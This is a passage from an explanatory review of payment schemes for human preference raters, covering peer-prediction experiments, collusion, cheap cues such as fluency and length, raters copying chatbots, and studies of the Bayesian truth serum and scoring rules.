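| 5. Flat pay | $0.90 | $0.90 | $0.90 | – |

A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy. Someone who gets M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest, or may claim M&M's every time. Gao and colleagues therefore used a hidden Markov model, which treats each player as following an unseen strategy that can change between rounds. Each strategy is defined by the chance of claiming M&M's after getting them and the chance of claiming them after getting gummy bears. The model estimated four strategies for each version from the candies and claims alone. In version 1, the chances were 99% and 4% for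 one strategy, which is nearly honest, and 100% and 99% for another, which means almost always claiming M&M's. A simpler method of classifying the games gave almost the same results.

In version 1, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players claimed M&M's in every round, and another third switched to doing so partway through. If groups formed at random, about 70% would have included at least one player who always claimed M&M's, so honesty was a losing strategy for the other two players in those groups. Only about 15% of players were honest for the whole game.

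In version 2, neither candy paid more than the other, which removed the obvious target. More players started out honest (32%, compared with 16% in version 1), but 36% of games still settled on gummy bears. Players wrote in the exit survey that they had deliberately coordinated on gummy bears because they were slightly more common, at 55% of all candy.

The redesigned payments in versions 3 and 4 discouraged collusion. In version 3, the only remaining way to settle on an agreed answer was for three players to make one claim and the fourth to make the other, and this happened in fewer than 5% of games. In version 4, fewer than 2% of games settled on identical claims. But no game in either version reached the honest equilibrium. More than half of the players in version 3 used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated payments rewarded. In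 version 4, players earned slightly more than they would have if everyone had been honest, so they had little reason to change.

On flat pay, two-thirds of the players told the truth in every round, although they gained nothing by it.

### Objections to the experiment

Real raters rarely face the same two or three partners 20 times in a row. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated play with fixed partners can create equilibria that a single round doesn't have, and they suggest shuffling the groups after each round. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) calls the repeated game far from normal crowd work. Players also learned what the others had claimed, which helped them find an agreed answer, but a rating platform doesn't need to show raters each other's choices.

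The comparison with flat pay has another weakness, because people on flat pay also played alone and never saw anyone else's claims. Some of their extra honesty may have come from playing alone rather than from the lack of incentives.

The instructions may have mattered too. Gao and colleagues wanted players to feel free to misreport, so they told them in the tutorial that any claim was acceptable and that the clown couldn't check it. In *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) object that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, whereas someone running a real survey would encourage people to be truthful.

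Finally, telling the truth took no effort, since players only had to name the candy on the screen. Lehmann argues that this strongly favors flat pay, which gives people no reason to make an effort. But requiring effort could also make collusion more tempting. If judging an answer takes four minutes, raters who agree on an answer in advance save that time and still get paid.

These objections make it doubtful that peer prediction would generally make raters less honest than flat pay does. They are less convincing as an explanation for the collusion itself. The players were strangers who couldn't communicate, and a typical game lasted five minutes, but almost half of the groups in version 1 still found the most profitable agreed answer.

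Kong and colleagues instead propose making honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. They prove that a designer can do this for a single question with two possible answers, if the designer knows the raters' shared prior beliefs. Higher pay may not be enough, though, because people have to notice an equilibrium before its pay can attract them. In Version 4, honesty paid more than three times as much as identical claims, and still no group settled on it.

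### Populations that learn from their pay

The payments Gao and colleagues tested all compare reports on a single task. The multi-task rules described earlier subtract agreement across different tasks, so constant answers earn nothing. This also removes the tipping point. In the earlier example, where raters who look are right 85% of the time, suppose a share x of peers always say "correct". An honest rater then earns an average of 0.245 × (1 − x) points, while a rater who also always says "correct" earns zero. An honest rater therefore earns more as long as anyone else is honest.

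Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes (2016), in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated what happens when raters gradually copy whatever pays. In their model, each strategy spreads or shrinks according to a formula that biologists first used to study evolution:

growth of a strategy = its share of the population × (its average pay − the population's average pay)

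The researchers started the population with different mixtures of honest raters and raters who always gave the same answer, then measured how many of those mixtures led to everyone being honest.

When the rule paid only for agreement, a population in which at least half the raters were honest could still end up giving identical answers. Populations also tended strongly towards constant answers under the scored forecasts of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. A design with three peers, similar to versions 3 and 4 of the Halloween game, did little better, because populations drifted very close to identical answers even though these are not an equilibrium under that design. Under the multi-task rule with two options, every starting mixture led to honesty.

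Adding a third option can bring the problem back. In one simulation, two of three options tended to go together, like "unsure" and "wrong" in the earlier example. Under the simple multi-task rule, almost every starting mixture led raters to merge the two options into one. On a real form, raters could learn never to tick "unsure". The correlated agreement rule led raters back to honest reporting, but only because the researchers had added a tiny penalty for misreporting. Without it, merging the options would have scored as well as reporting them separately.

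To test whether these patterns held in more realistic conditions, Shnayder and colleagues built 104 models from the online-course grades described earlier and ran each from 100 random starting mixtures. Correlated agreement was among the most reliable rules. The simple multi-task rule did very well on some questions and badly on others, because many of the grading scales had correlated options.

The simulations omit some things that matter for real raters. They assume that looking at the task takes no effort, that nobody reverses their reports, and that the students' actual grades are honest. If looking took 10 cents' worth of effort and each point were worth $1, an honest rater in the earlier example would come out ahead only if more than about 41% of peers were honest, so there would be a tipping point again. The researchers call for tests with real people.

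### What learners can and cannot agree on

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) use proofs rather than simulations in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*. In their model, two raters, Alice and Bob, judge a series of answers. In each round they can tell the truth, say the opposite, always say "correct" or always say "wrong". Alice gains a point if her report matches Bob's on the current answer, and loses a point if it matches Bob's report on the previous one.

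Constant answers earn almost nothing here too, because the gains and losses cancel except at the two ends of the sequence. If Alice always says "correct", her total after 10,000 rounds lies between −1 and 1. Honest raters with the accuracy assumed above would each have about 2,450 points.

Feng and colleagues prove that certain learners will, with probability 1, end up either both honest or both reversing every report. These learners choose each strategy with a probability that depends on how much it would have earned so far. The argument runs roughly as follows:

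1. Constant answers never build up a lead, so both learners keep trying honesty or reversal.
2. If one is honest and the other reverses, both lose points, so this can't last.
3. Sooner or later, chance gives both learners a large enough total for the same strategy.
4. Each then has more reason to stick with it, and the lead grows.

Feng and colleagues have since corrected the theorem by requiring that the chance of trying other strategies fall quickly enough as the best one's lead grows. The theorem applies only when there are two possible reports and the learners know what every strategy would have earned. Raters usually know only what they were paid. With many pairs of raters, some may settle on honesty and others on reversal, though a few trusted answers would be enough to identify the reversed ones.

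Feng and colleagues also prove a less encouraging theorem about learners with "no regret", meaning that in the long run no fixed strategy would have earned them noticeably more on average against the same partner. That sounds like a fair description of sensible raters. But for any payment rule that depends only on a fixed number of recent rounds, two such learners can follow a schedule of reports that has nothing to do with what they see.

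For example, Alice and Bob could agree to alternate between "correct" and "wrong". They would always match on the current answer and never match on the previous one, so each would earn a full point per round, about four times as much as honest raters. A developer could stop this trick by showing the answers to each rater in a different order. But raters could instead agree to choose "correct" or "wrong" based on something visible in the answers.

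### How preference raters might coordinate

Worker forums are the most obvious place for raters to agree openly on answers. Gao and colleagues monitored several of them during the experiment and made their presence known to discourage people from discussing the game. A developer could do the same, but probably couldn't watch private chats.

Some raters can gain by agreeing on an answer even if the rest are honest. According to *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025), groups up to a certain size, which a designer can calculate, can't gain by agreeing to misreport under the original form of peer prediction, but larger groups can. Suppose 100 people played the Halloween game with the first set of payments, and the clown compared each of them with a random other player. If 25 of them agreed to always claim M&M's, each would earn slightly more than if everyone were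 honest, but if only 24 agreed, each would earn slightly less.

Raters can also drift towards the same answer without coordinating, because they read the same guidelines. An instruction such as "if you can't decide, choose the more detailed answer" would let every doubtful rater predict what the other doubtful raters will choose. Some researchers try to make raters more alike. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that use training and reworded questions to try to bring people's stated preferences closer to the formulas assumed in reward modelling.

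Faltings and colleagues measured how much a shared hint can shift reports. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd. The photograph showed 34. Without a hint, the workers' average count was off by about 1. When the instructions included a hint that such images contained 60 devices on average, the average was off by 5.6.

A bonus for matching another worker's count reduced that error only to 3.3. The researchers then tried a version of their peer truth serum, a rule that pays more for matching on an answer that few people are expected to give. A match near the hinted number earned 1 cent, a match anywhere else earned 6 cents, and the error fell to 0.8. This result is more favorable to peer prediction than the Halloween experiment, and the setting is closer to real rating work because each person did the task once and saw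 no one else's answers. However, all the workers looked at the same photograph, and the difference between the two bonuses narrowly missed statistical significance. The developer also has to know in advance which way the raters will lean. Faltings and colleagues point out that raters can still settle on an agreed answer under their rule, with everyone reporting one of the least likely values.

A common habit may be the hardest kind of coordination to prevent. Suppose some raters always choose the longer of two answers, while the longer answer is actually better only half the time. If the developer shows each pair in a random order, the simple multi-task rule pays as follows:

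| What the two raters do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across different pairs | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest and right 85% of the time | 74.5% | 50% | 0.245 |
| One is honest, the other picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The habit pays twice as much as honesty, because it produces different choices on different pairs and so avoids the penalty for constant answers. Once about a third of the raters have it, the rest would earn more by adopting it. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on multi-task rules that raters who coordinate on some unintended signal may do better than honest ones, a limitation that Gao and other researchers had pointed out.

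A developer who suspects that raters share a particular habit can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for raters who copy a chatbot's choices. The agreement it subtracts is measured only across questions on which the chatbot made the same choice. The same idea should work for length. If the developer compares only pairs in which the longer answer appears on the same side, raters who always choose the longer answer agree 100% of the time both on the same pair and across pairs, so they earn nothing. Honest raters would still earn 0.245. But this works only for habits that the developer has thought of and can measure.

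Raters who favor longer answers especially penalize honest doubt, because "I don't know" is nearly always the shorter answer. Suppose honest raters would split evenly between an abstention and a long guess. If half of all raters choose the longer answer and the other half rate honestly, the guess wins 75% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model would then score the guess 1.1 points above the abstention, whereas honest ratings alone would give them equal scores.

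## Do the payments buy effort?

Raters who always choose the longer answer may sincerely believe that longer answers are better, and never check them for mistakes. A payment rule can get these raters to report what they believe without giving them a reason to find out more. Failing to check does at least as much harm as lying, because a rater who hasn't noticed that a confident guess is wrong won't know to prefer an honest "I don't know" to it.

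### When a cheap cue pays better

Suppose raters can judge a chatbot's answers by checking the facts or by fluency. Checking the facts takes 10 cents' worth of effort and gives the right verdict 85% of the time. Judging by fluency means calling fluent answers correct and clumsy ones incorrect, which takes no effort. Half of all answers are correct. Half are fluent, and 60% of those are correct. Each rater correctly tells whether an answer is fluent 95% of the time, so judging by fluency gives the right verdict 59% of the time.

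The table shows what raters earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule, which rewards agreement on the same answer and subtracts agreement across different answers.

| What the rater does | What the peer does | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Verifies the facts | Verifies the facts | 0.245 |
| Judges by fluency | Verifies the facts | 0.063 |
| Verifies the facts | Judges by fluency | 0.063 |
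| Judges by fluency | Judges by fluency | 0.405 |

Two raters who judge by fluency earn much more than two who verify, because people agree about fluency more often than about facts. If a point is worth $1 and everyone else verifies, a rater still does better by verifying (14.5 cents after the cost of the effort) than by judging fluency (6.3 cents). But once about 16% of raters judge by fluency, the rest would earn more by doing the same. Raising the pay doesn't solve this, because it also raises the reward for judging by fluency. However much a point is worth, the threshold stays below 35%.

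If all the raters judged by fluency, they would approve 95% of fluent answers, whether right or wrong. A language model trained on their verdicts would learn to write fluently but would not be rewarded for expressing uncertainty.

In *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, Kong and Schoenebeck (2018) give an example in which people grade essays. A grader judges an essay's quality correctly 70% of the time, its writing 90% of the time and its length every time. Under the multi-task rule, two graders would average 0.08 points for reporting quality, 0.32 for reporting on the writing and 0.5 for reporting length. Good essays in the example are usually well written, so a grader who looked only at the writing would be right about quality 74% of the time, slightly more often than one who tried to judge quality directly. An easily judged cue can therefore be a good guide at first, but it loses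 its value if a language model learns during training to present its mistakes in polished prose.

A developer can't see this happening from the rate of agreement. Liu and Chen (2017), in *Sequential Peer Prediction*, propose a way to find the best bonus when the cost of effort varies and the developer doesn't know it. In their model, raters make an effort only on tasks where it costs less than some threshold, which depends on the bonus. The developer tries different bonuses and estimates the raters' accuracy from m, the share of verdicts that match:

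accuracy = ½ + ½√(2m − 1)

Raters who verify agree with each other 74.5% of the time, and the formula correctly estimates their accuracy at 85%. Raters who judge by fluency agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 95%, although they are right only 59% of the time. Even without a shared cue, the threshold leads raters to skip the answers that are hardest to verify, which may include many of a model's confident guesses about obscure facts.

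### Why spot checks may work better alone

In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove that this problem affects every peer-prediction rule that works with any group of three or more raters and doesn't require the designer to know how raters' impressions are related. For any such rule, there are situations in which every rater would be better off, after accounting for effort, if they all reported a cue that takes little effort to observe.

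To prove the theorem, suppose raters' impressions of fluency follow exactly the same statistical pattern as their careful judgments of accuracy. The rule uses only the reports, so it must pay the same for either. Judging accuracy takes effort and judging fluency doesn't, so every rater prefers the fluency equilibrium. The theorem doesn't show that this happens with every task. Honest work can still pay best if raters agree much more in their careful judgments than in their impressions of any easy cue.

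A developer could break the tie with trusted answers, by spot-checking some verdicts and paying for the rest with either a flat fee or peer prediction. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that peer prediction requires more spot checks than the flat fee, even though it uses extra information. Their proof covers all the peer-prediction rules they knew of, including the multi-task rules and the robust Bayesian truth serum.

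In the fluency example, suppose the developer compares a share p of the verdicts with those of a trusted person who is always right, again subtracting agreement across different answers. On a spot-checked answer, a rater who verifies averages 0.35 points and one who judges by fluency averages 0.09. Let c be the cost of verifying, measured in points. With a flat fee for the other answers, verifying pays best if

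0.26p > c

If the developer uses peer prediction for the other answers, raters who all judge by fluency earn 0.16 more on each of them than raters who all verify. To make honest work the better-paid equilibrium, the spot checks have to outweigh that as well:

0.26p > c + 0.16(1 − p)

The table shows the share of answers the developer would have to spot-check if verifying costs 10 cents.

| Value of a point | Flat fee for the rest | Peer prediction for the rest |
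|---|---|---|
| $1 | 38% | 62% |
| $5 | 8% | 43% |
| $20 | 2% | 39% |

The developer could instead try to eliminate the fluency equilibrium by spot-checking so often that each rater would verify even if nobody else did. At $5 a point, that would take spot checks on 60% of the answers, because a rater who verifies alone also gives up the money for agreeing with the others. Raters on a flat fee have no such money to lose. The flat fee also gives a stronger guarantee, since verifying pays best whatever the other raters do.

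Some of the theorem's assumptions favor the flat fee. It requires honest work to be the best-paying equilibrium, not just an equilibrium. In the example, if all raters started out verifying, they would have no reason to stop, even without spot checks, as long as few of them started judging by fluency. The theorem also assumes that if verifying were free and there were no spot checks, the low-effort equilibrium would still exist and pay better than honesty. It counts only spot checks, not money, because the researchers had in mind students who earn grades. A paid rater might dislike a scheme in which a few spot checks at $20 a point decide much of the pay.

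Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a flat-fee peer-grading system worked well over three years in a large class. They also describe a compromise by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues, who arrange students in a tree. Teachers check the students at the top, and students in each lower layer earn their marks by peer prediction. Honest work is the only equilibrium if the incentive at the top is strong enough and all students know which layer they are in.

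### Subtracting the cheap cue

Another reply is to stop paying for agreement that a superficial cue could have produced. Kong and Schoenebeck do this by asking raters for more than one judgment. They assume that people who look carefully also know what careless people will say. Someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa probably also knows that most people will guess Florida. An essay grader could report a careful grade and, optionally, the grade someone would give after checking only the grammar. The rule then pays more for the careful grade because it counts only the information that the grammar-based grade doesn't provide.

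The two questions on a form for judging a chatbot's answers might be "Is this correct?" and "Would it look correct to someone who skimmed it?" The second would also help the developer find wrong answers that look right. However, the designer has to know which judgments take little effort and which take a lot, or collect enough ratings to work it out, and raters have to answer an extra question.

If the developer can measure the cue directly, raters don't have to report it. The developer can subtract the agreement measured across equally fluent answers only, the same correction described earlier for length. The table shows how well this works when the developer's measure of fluency is imperfect.

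| Accuracy of the developer's measure | Both raters verify | Both judge by fluency |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.245 | 0.405 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.235 | 0 |

An 80% accurate measure isn't enough, because judging by fluency still pays more than verifying and takes no effort. At 90% accuracy, verifying pays about 0.09 points more, which covers its 10-cent cost only if a point is worth more than about $1.08.

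### Experiments on effort

The experimental evidence is more encouraging than the theory, though most of the experiments tested simple tasks. Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016) summarize several of them in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, Daniel Chen and John Horton compared many reward schemes for inexpert raters classifying a website's content. The schemes based on agreement between workers performed best. Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu asked workers to count the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a comparison with known answers did.

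That result may not contradict the case for spot checks, because counting nouns offers few shortcuts. Workers who don't count can't easily guess what the others will say, so agreement requires effort. Comparing two polished chatbot essays offers many more shortcuts. In a task closer to expert judgment, Christopher Harris paid résumé screeners based on their agreement with a human resources specialist, which is a form of spot check. This also improved accuracy significantly.

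Radanovic and colleagues ran their own test of a version of the peer truth serum. Their rule calculates how common each answer is across similar tasks. If a share R of all the reports give a certain answer, a rater who matches a peer on it earns 1/R − 1 points, and a rater who doesn't match loses 1 point. Matching on an answer that makes up half of all reports therefore earns 1 point, and matching on one that makes up a tenth earns 9. A rater who picks an answer without looking at the task matches a peer with probability R, so the average payment is

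R × (1/R − 1) − (1 − R) = 0

The test took place in a university course on artificial intelligence. After each of three quizzes, students graded parts of each other's work for bonus points, and the researchers compared their grades with those of the teaching assistants. One group received a fixed bonus, another earned points for matching a peer, and the third earned points under the peer truth serum. The groups switched schemes after each quiz. In the first two quizzes, when each student graded four partial solutions, the schemes made no significant difference. The researchers then raised the number to ten, with these results:

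| Scheme in the third quiz | Students | Wrong grades |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | 14 | 11.98% |
| Points for matching a peer | 16 | 10.48% |
| Peer truth serum | 16 | 6.88% |

The peer truth serum cut errors by more than 40% compared with the fixed bonus. But the difference appeared in only one of three quizzes, where it was barely significant (p = 0.0497), and the groups were small. Only one group used each scheme in that quiz, so the group with the peer truth serum may have contained more careful graders. The students also had the correct solutions in front of them, which made verifying much easier than for someone judging a chatbot's answer.

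Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, report that Swissnoise, an online polling platform, randomly assigned users either to a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, or to the peer truth serum. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. This suggests that payments based on other people's reports can work as well as payments based on the outcome, but it doesn't show that either works better than a flat fee.

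### Does better work earn more?

Even a rule that rewards effort on average can pay a particular rater unfairly. In the earlier example of the multi-task rule, a rater who is right 85% of the time averages 0.245 points per answer and one who is right 70% of the time averages 0.14. But individual payments depend so much on luck that after 100 answers, the less accurate rater will have earned more about one time in eight. Raters who learn from their pay may not notice that careful work earns more.

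In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) tested how closely payments follow the quality of people's work. They simulated classes of 500 students who graded each other's assignments, and used real grades from four semesters of an algorithms course. For each payment rule, they measured how well the payments ranked students by the accuracy of their grading.

Most of the peer-prediction rules did poorly, including the correlated agreement rule. A much simpler method, which penalizes students for the squared distance between the grade they give and the average grade, was among the best on both simulated and real data. But students could easily game it by reporting a grade halfway between their true impression and the usual grade.

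Adding a statistical model of graders' biases and reliability improved some of the rules. One of the improved rules followed quality fairly well, and in simulations students gained essentially nothing on average from any of the dishonest strategies that Burrell and Schoenebeck tried. The model relied on knowledge of how students grade, so a developer would need a similar model of how people rate chatbots. The researchers left for future work the problem that students might all learn to judge by the same easy cues, such as typos or the introduction alone.

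### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can now, with little effort, paste the question and both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. Raters who use the same chatbot will usually agree, so ordinary peer prediction would pay them well, but the developer could have obtained the same labels more cheaply by asking the chatbot directly. If the chatbot is similar to the model in training, it may miss the same mistakes the model does.

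Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that up to 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models for a summarization task. The share among preference raters today could be higher, because the models have improved, or lower, because choosing between two answers is less work than writing a summary. Language model use is also harder to detect in preference ratings, because a click has no writing style to analyze.

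The correction for copying described earlier subtracts agreement only across questions on which a chatbot made the same choice. It works if, after the subtraction, careful people still agree with each other more than copiers do. Zhang and colleagues tested that condition on two sets of subjective labels and five language models. It held consistently when the developer and the copiers used the same model, but a developer may not know which chatbot the raters use.

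Zhang and colleagues also simulated cheaters and found that their method was the most reliable of those they compared when the crowd was mixed. It can catch raters who copy some or all of their answers, or who answer some questions at random. More elaborate cheating is harder to catch, such as when a rater forms an opinion but answers "yes" if either that opinion or the chatbot's answer is "yes". They conclude that detecting every such strategy may require many trusted answers, which peer prediction is supposed to avoid.

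Written explanations give a developer more information than clicks. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) scores a review by how well it helps a language model predict another person's review of the same item. In one version, the language model also sees a summary of the item, so a reviewer gains little by repeating the summary.

They tested this on reviews of 300 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020, before AI-written reviews were common. When they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, the average score fell significantly, and it fell further with the weaker GPT-3.5. Both drops were larger when the language model was shown the paper's abstract. A developer who asks raters to explain their preferences could try a similar method, showing the model the user's question and the two answers instead of an abstract.

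But GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one might write reviews that score as well as a person's. The test also replaced only one review at a time and compared it with a human-written one. If both raters pasted the task into the same chatbot, their explanations might predict each other very well.

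## Do people respond to these incentives as the theory says?

Some raters copy a chatbot because it takes less work than judging. The proofs behind payment rules assume that raters will also notice and act on much smaller differences in expected pay. Economists and psychologists have tested this mainly on students and online workers, who stated probabilities or filled in surveys. Most participants were fairly honest, but often for reasons that had little to do with the payment formula.

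### Paying in chances of a prize

Strictly proper scoring rules have the strongest theoretical support, because a rater's best report doesn't depend on what other raters do. But the basic proof assumes that people care only about their average pay. Suppose a rater values money by its square root and is 80% sure of an answer. Under the $9 Brier payment described earlier, the rater does best by reporting about 74%, which reduces the loss if the answer is wrong.

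The binarized scoring rule avoids this problem by paying in chances of winning a fixed prize. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, traces the idea to Leonard Savage, and Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui published the version now in common use in 2013. A rater who states a probability c that an answer is right wins the prize with a chance of

1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right, 1 − c² if it is wrong

These are the Brier scores plus 1, so the total chance of winning is highest when c matches the rater's true belief. The rater gets either the prize or nothing, so anyone who wants the prize should want the highest total chance, whatever their attitude to risk. The table shows the options for a rater who is 80% sure.

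| Stated probability | Chance of winning if right | Chance of winning if wrong | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The rater has to combine the two middle columns correctly to see that 80% is the best report. Someone who only compares rows may notice that moving from 80% to 70% raises one chance of winning by 15 points and lowers the other by only 5. That misreport actually lowers the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth 8 cents on an $8 prize.

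In early tests, Hossain and Okui found that the rule worked better than the version that pays in money, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed this with a slightly different design. But many people could still misreport under the better rule.

### When the numbers make reports worse

Experimenters can't usually tell whether people are reporting their true beliefs. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, solved this by telling people the correct probability before asking for it. In each of ten rounds, students in Pittsburgh learned the chance that a random draw had picked a red urn over a blue one (3 in 10, for example). They then stated the probability that the red urn had been picked, for a chance at $8. The researchers told everyone that the most accurate guess gave the best chance of winning.

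One group of about 60 participants also saw the chances of winning for any answer they considered. A second group saw these chances and had a calculator that worked out the total chance. A third group saw no numbers. A report counted as false if it differed from the stated probability. False reports in the first group were off by an average of 17 percentage points.

| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the truth wasn't 50% | Reports that leaned towards 50% when the truth wasn't 50% |
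|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Chances of winning and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Of the people who saw the chances of winning, 15% were truthful in every round, compared with 50% of those who saw no numbers. A fourth group started without numbers but learned after each round the chance of winning their answers had given them. The share of their reports that were false rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

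Attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Several participants explained that they stayed near 50% because that answer gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it was. Participants also shifted their answers toward 50% on harder questions, where they saw balls drawn from the urn and had to update their estimate. When the correct answer was well away from 50%, people who saw their chances of winning answered exactly 50% in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for those who saw no numbers.

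*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* (Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, 2025) confirmed the lean, but only by reanalyzing the original data. Lehmann ran a new experiment, registered as *Replication* (2025), but it had 8 participants instead of the planned 140, too few to support a conclusion.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) provides better evidence. It compares the binarized rule with simply asking people and with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method, which is used to find the lottery odds that a person considers as good as a bet on the event. Both paid methods took more time and effort than simply asking, and neither clearly improved accuracy. The binarized rule systematically led to larger errors, even among people who were good with probabilities.

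Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. They asked students in Ohio for the chance of drawing red from a jar in which 12 of 20 balls were red. Of those who saw the payments under the binarized rule, 96.6% answered correctly, compared with 92.1% of those who saw no numbers. For a coin flip, 84.8% of the first group and 93.7% of the second answered correctly. Students also answered questions in pairs after discussing them by chat, and two coders searched the chats for signs of manipulation. Of 61 pairs under the binarized rule, 43 neither experimented with the payment calculator nor departed from a belief they had stated. The others used the calculator mostly on questions they found hard.

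Healy and Kagel suspect that the Pittsburgh result is partly due to the interface. Participants there clicked on a slider and saw the payment figures change as they moved it, whereas students in Ohio typed a number. The slider alone can't explain the result, because the Pittsburgh group that saw no figures also used it and misreported half as often. But seeing the payments change as they move a slider may well lead people to look for an attractive pair of odds.

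Healy and Kagel also tested the rule described earlier that rewards exaggeration by subtracting the plain distance between report and result. About 90% of individuals and all pairs still gave the honest answer for the jar. This supports the skeptics' claim that most people tell the truth when lying gains them little, at least on a question that takes no effort.

Other research is divided on whether to pay for accuracy at all. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But a review by Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021), *Experimental methods*, concluded that simple unpaid questions seem to do about as well as complex paid methods.

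### A promise that honesty pays

The researchers gave the Pittsburgh group without numbers an honesty assurance, telling them that truth paid best without showing them the formula. Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum do the same, because few people could follow a score built from logarithms and other people's predictions. Lehmann points out that such experiments test the assurance rather than the serum, since participants can't respond to a formula they don't know. They might behave the same way if the experimenter set their pay at random. Lehmann calls relying on such assurances the "intimidation method" and compares it to hooking people up to a fake lie detector.

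*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reports the best-known experiments. People were asked which names, brands and scientific terms they recognized, and a third of the items were invented. Claiming to know an invented item is a sign of bluffing or carelessness, so the task is a fair stand-in for false confidence. One group heard that an MIT professor had developed a scoring method that rewarded honesty, and the other group was only asked to be honest. Within each group, some people also earned a bonus for every item they claimed to recognize. The table shows how often people claimed to recognize invented items.

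| Experiment | Request only | Request, with bonus for claims | Serum and assurance | Serum and assurance, with bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (bonus of 10 cents) | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second (bonus of 25 cents) | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The bonus more than doubled false claims among people who had only heard a request, but had almost no effect on the serum group. In another experiment, where everyone earned 15 cents per claim, people who had signed a solemn oath to tell the truth claimed to recognize 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% for the serum group.

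Weaver and Prelec also asked people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, which funds arts projects in the United States. In a real vote, 44% were in favor, compared with 76% in a hypothetical vote and 47% in a hypothetical vote with the serum and its assurance. The groups averaged fewer than 30 people. A similar study by Lint Barrage and Min Sok Lee in 2010 found a weaker effect, with support at 40% in real votes, 81% in hypothetical ones and 66% with the serum. Simply warning people about the bias worked as well, and the assurance affected only women and people with no experience of such studies.

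One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments left out the assurance. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and on those of earlier participants, then showed them the payments after each item. False claims fell as the survey went on, and in the last quarter there were significantly fewer than in the group from the second experiment that had received only a request. So people can learn from the payments themselves that bluffing loses money.

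But Weaver and Prelec took the scores in that experiment from the earlier serum group, so participants couldn't have changed them by agreeing on an answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a group whose members score one another would learn to be honest. In the Halloween experiment on peer prediction, where players did score one another, many learned to collude.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), came closer to separating the effect of the assurance from the effect of the payment. They had online workers flip coins and roll dice, and paid them extra for reporting heads and high numbers, which gave them a reason to lie. According to Lehmann's review, an assurance reduced the exaggeration, and showing people their scores as well added little. The experiment was a better test of the assurance than of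 the serum, because the odds of a coin flip are common knowledge and people have no private information for the serum to elicit.

Where people have no reason to exaggerate, the assurance seems to change little. Aurélien Baillon and colleagues found in 2022 that it made no difference to what people reported about their health, well-being and language skills. When the survey form had one answer already selected, people in the serum group were slightly less likely to leave it there. In the same year, Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated a study in which the serum had changed people's opinions on questions such as free will and the morality of torture. They planned for 175 people in each of four groups:

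- The first group earned a flat fee.
- The second could also win a bonus as large as the serum's.
- The third predicted other people's answers, with no bonus.
- The fourth had the serum, with its assurance, predictions and bonus.

There was no significant difference between the flat fee and the Bayesian truth serum. There was weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, so an effect that earlier studies attributed to the serum's payments may have come from asking for predictions.

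Preference raters seldom gain by exaggerating, so an assurance may not make them much more sincere, but it might make them more careful. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the serum group spent almost a minute longer on the survey than the others, who took six and a half minutes. In the website-rating study by Shaw and colleagues, an assurance led to more accurate ratings than a proper scoring rule did.

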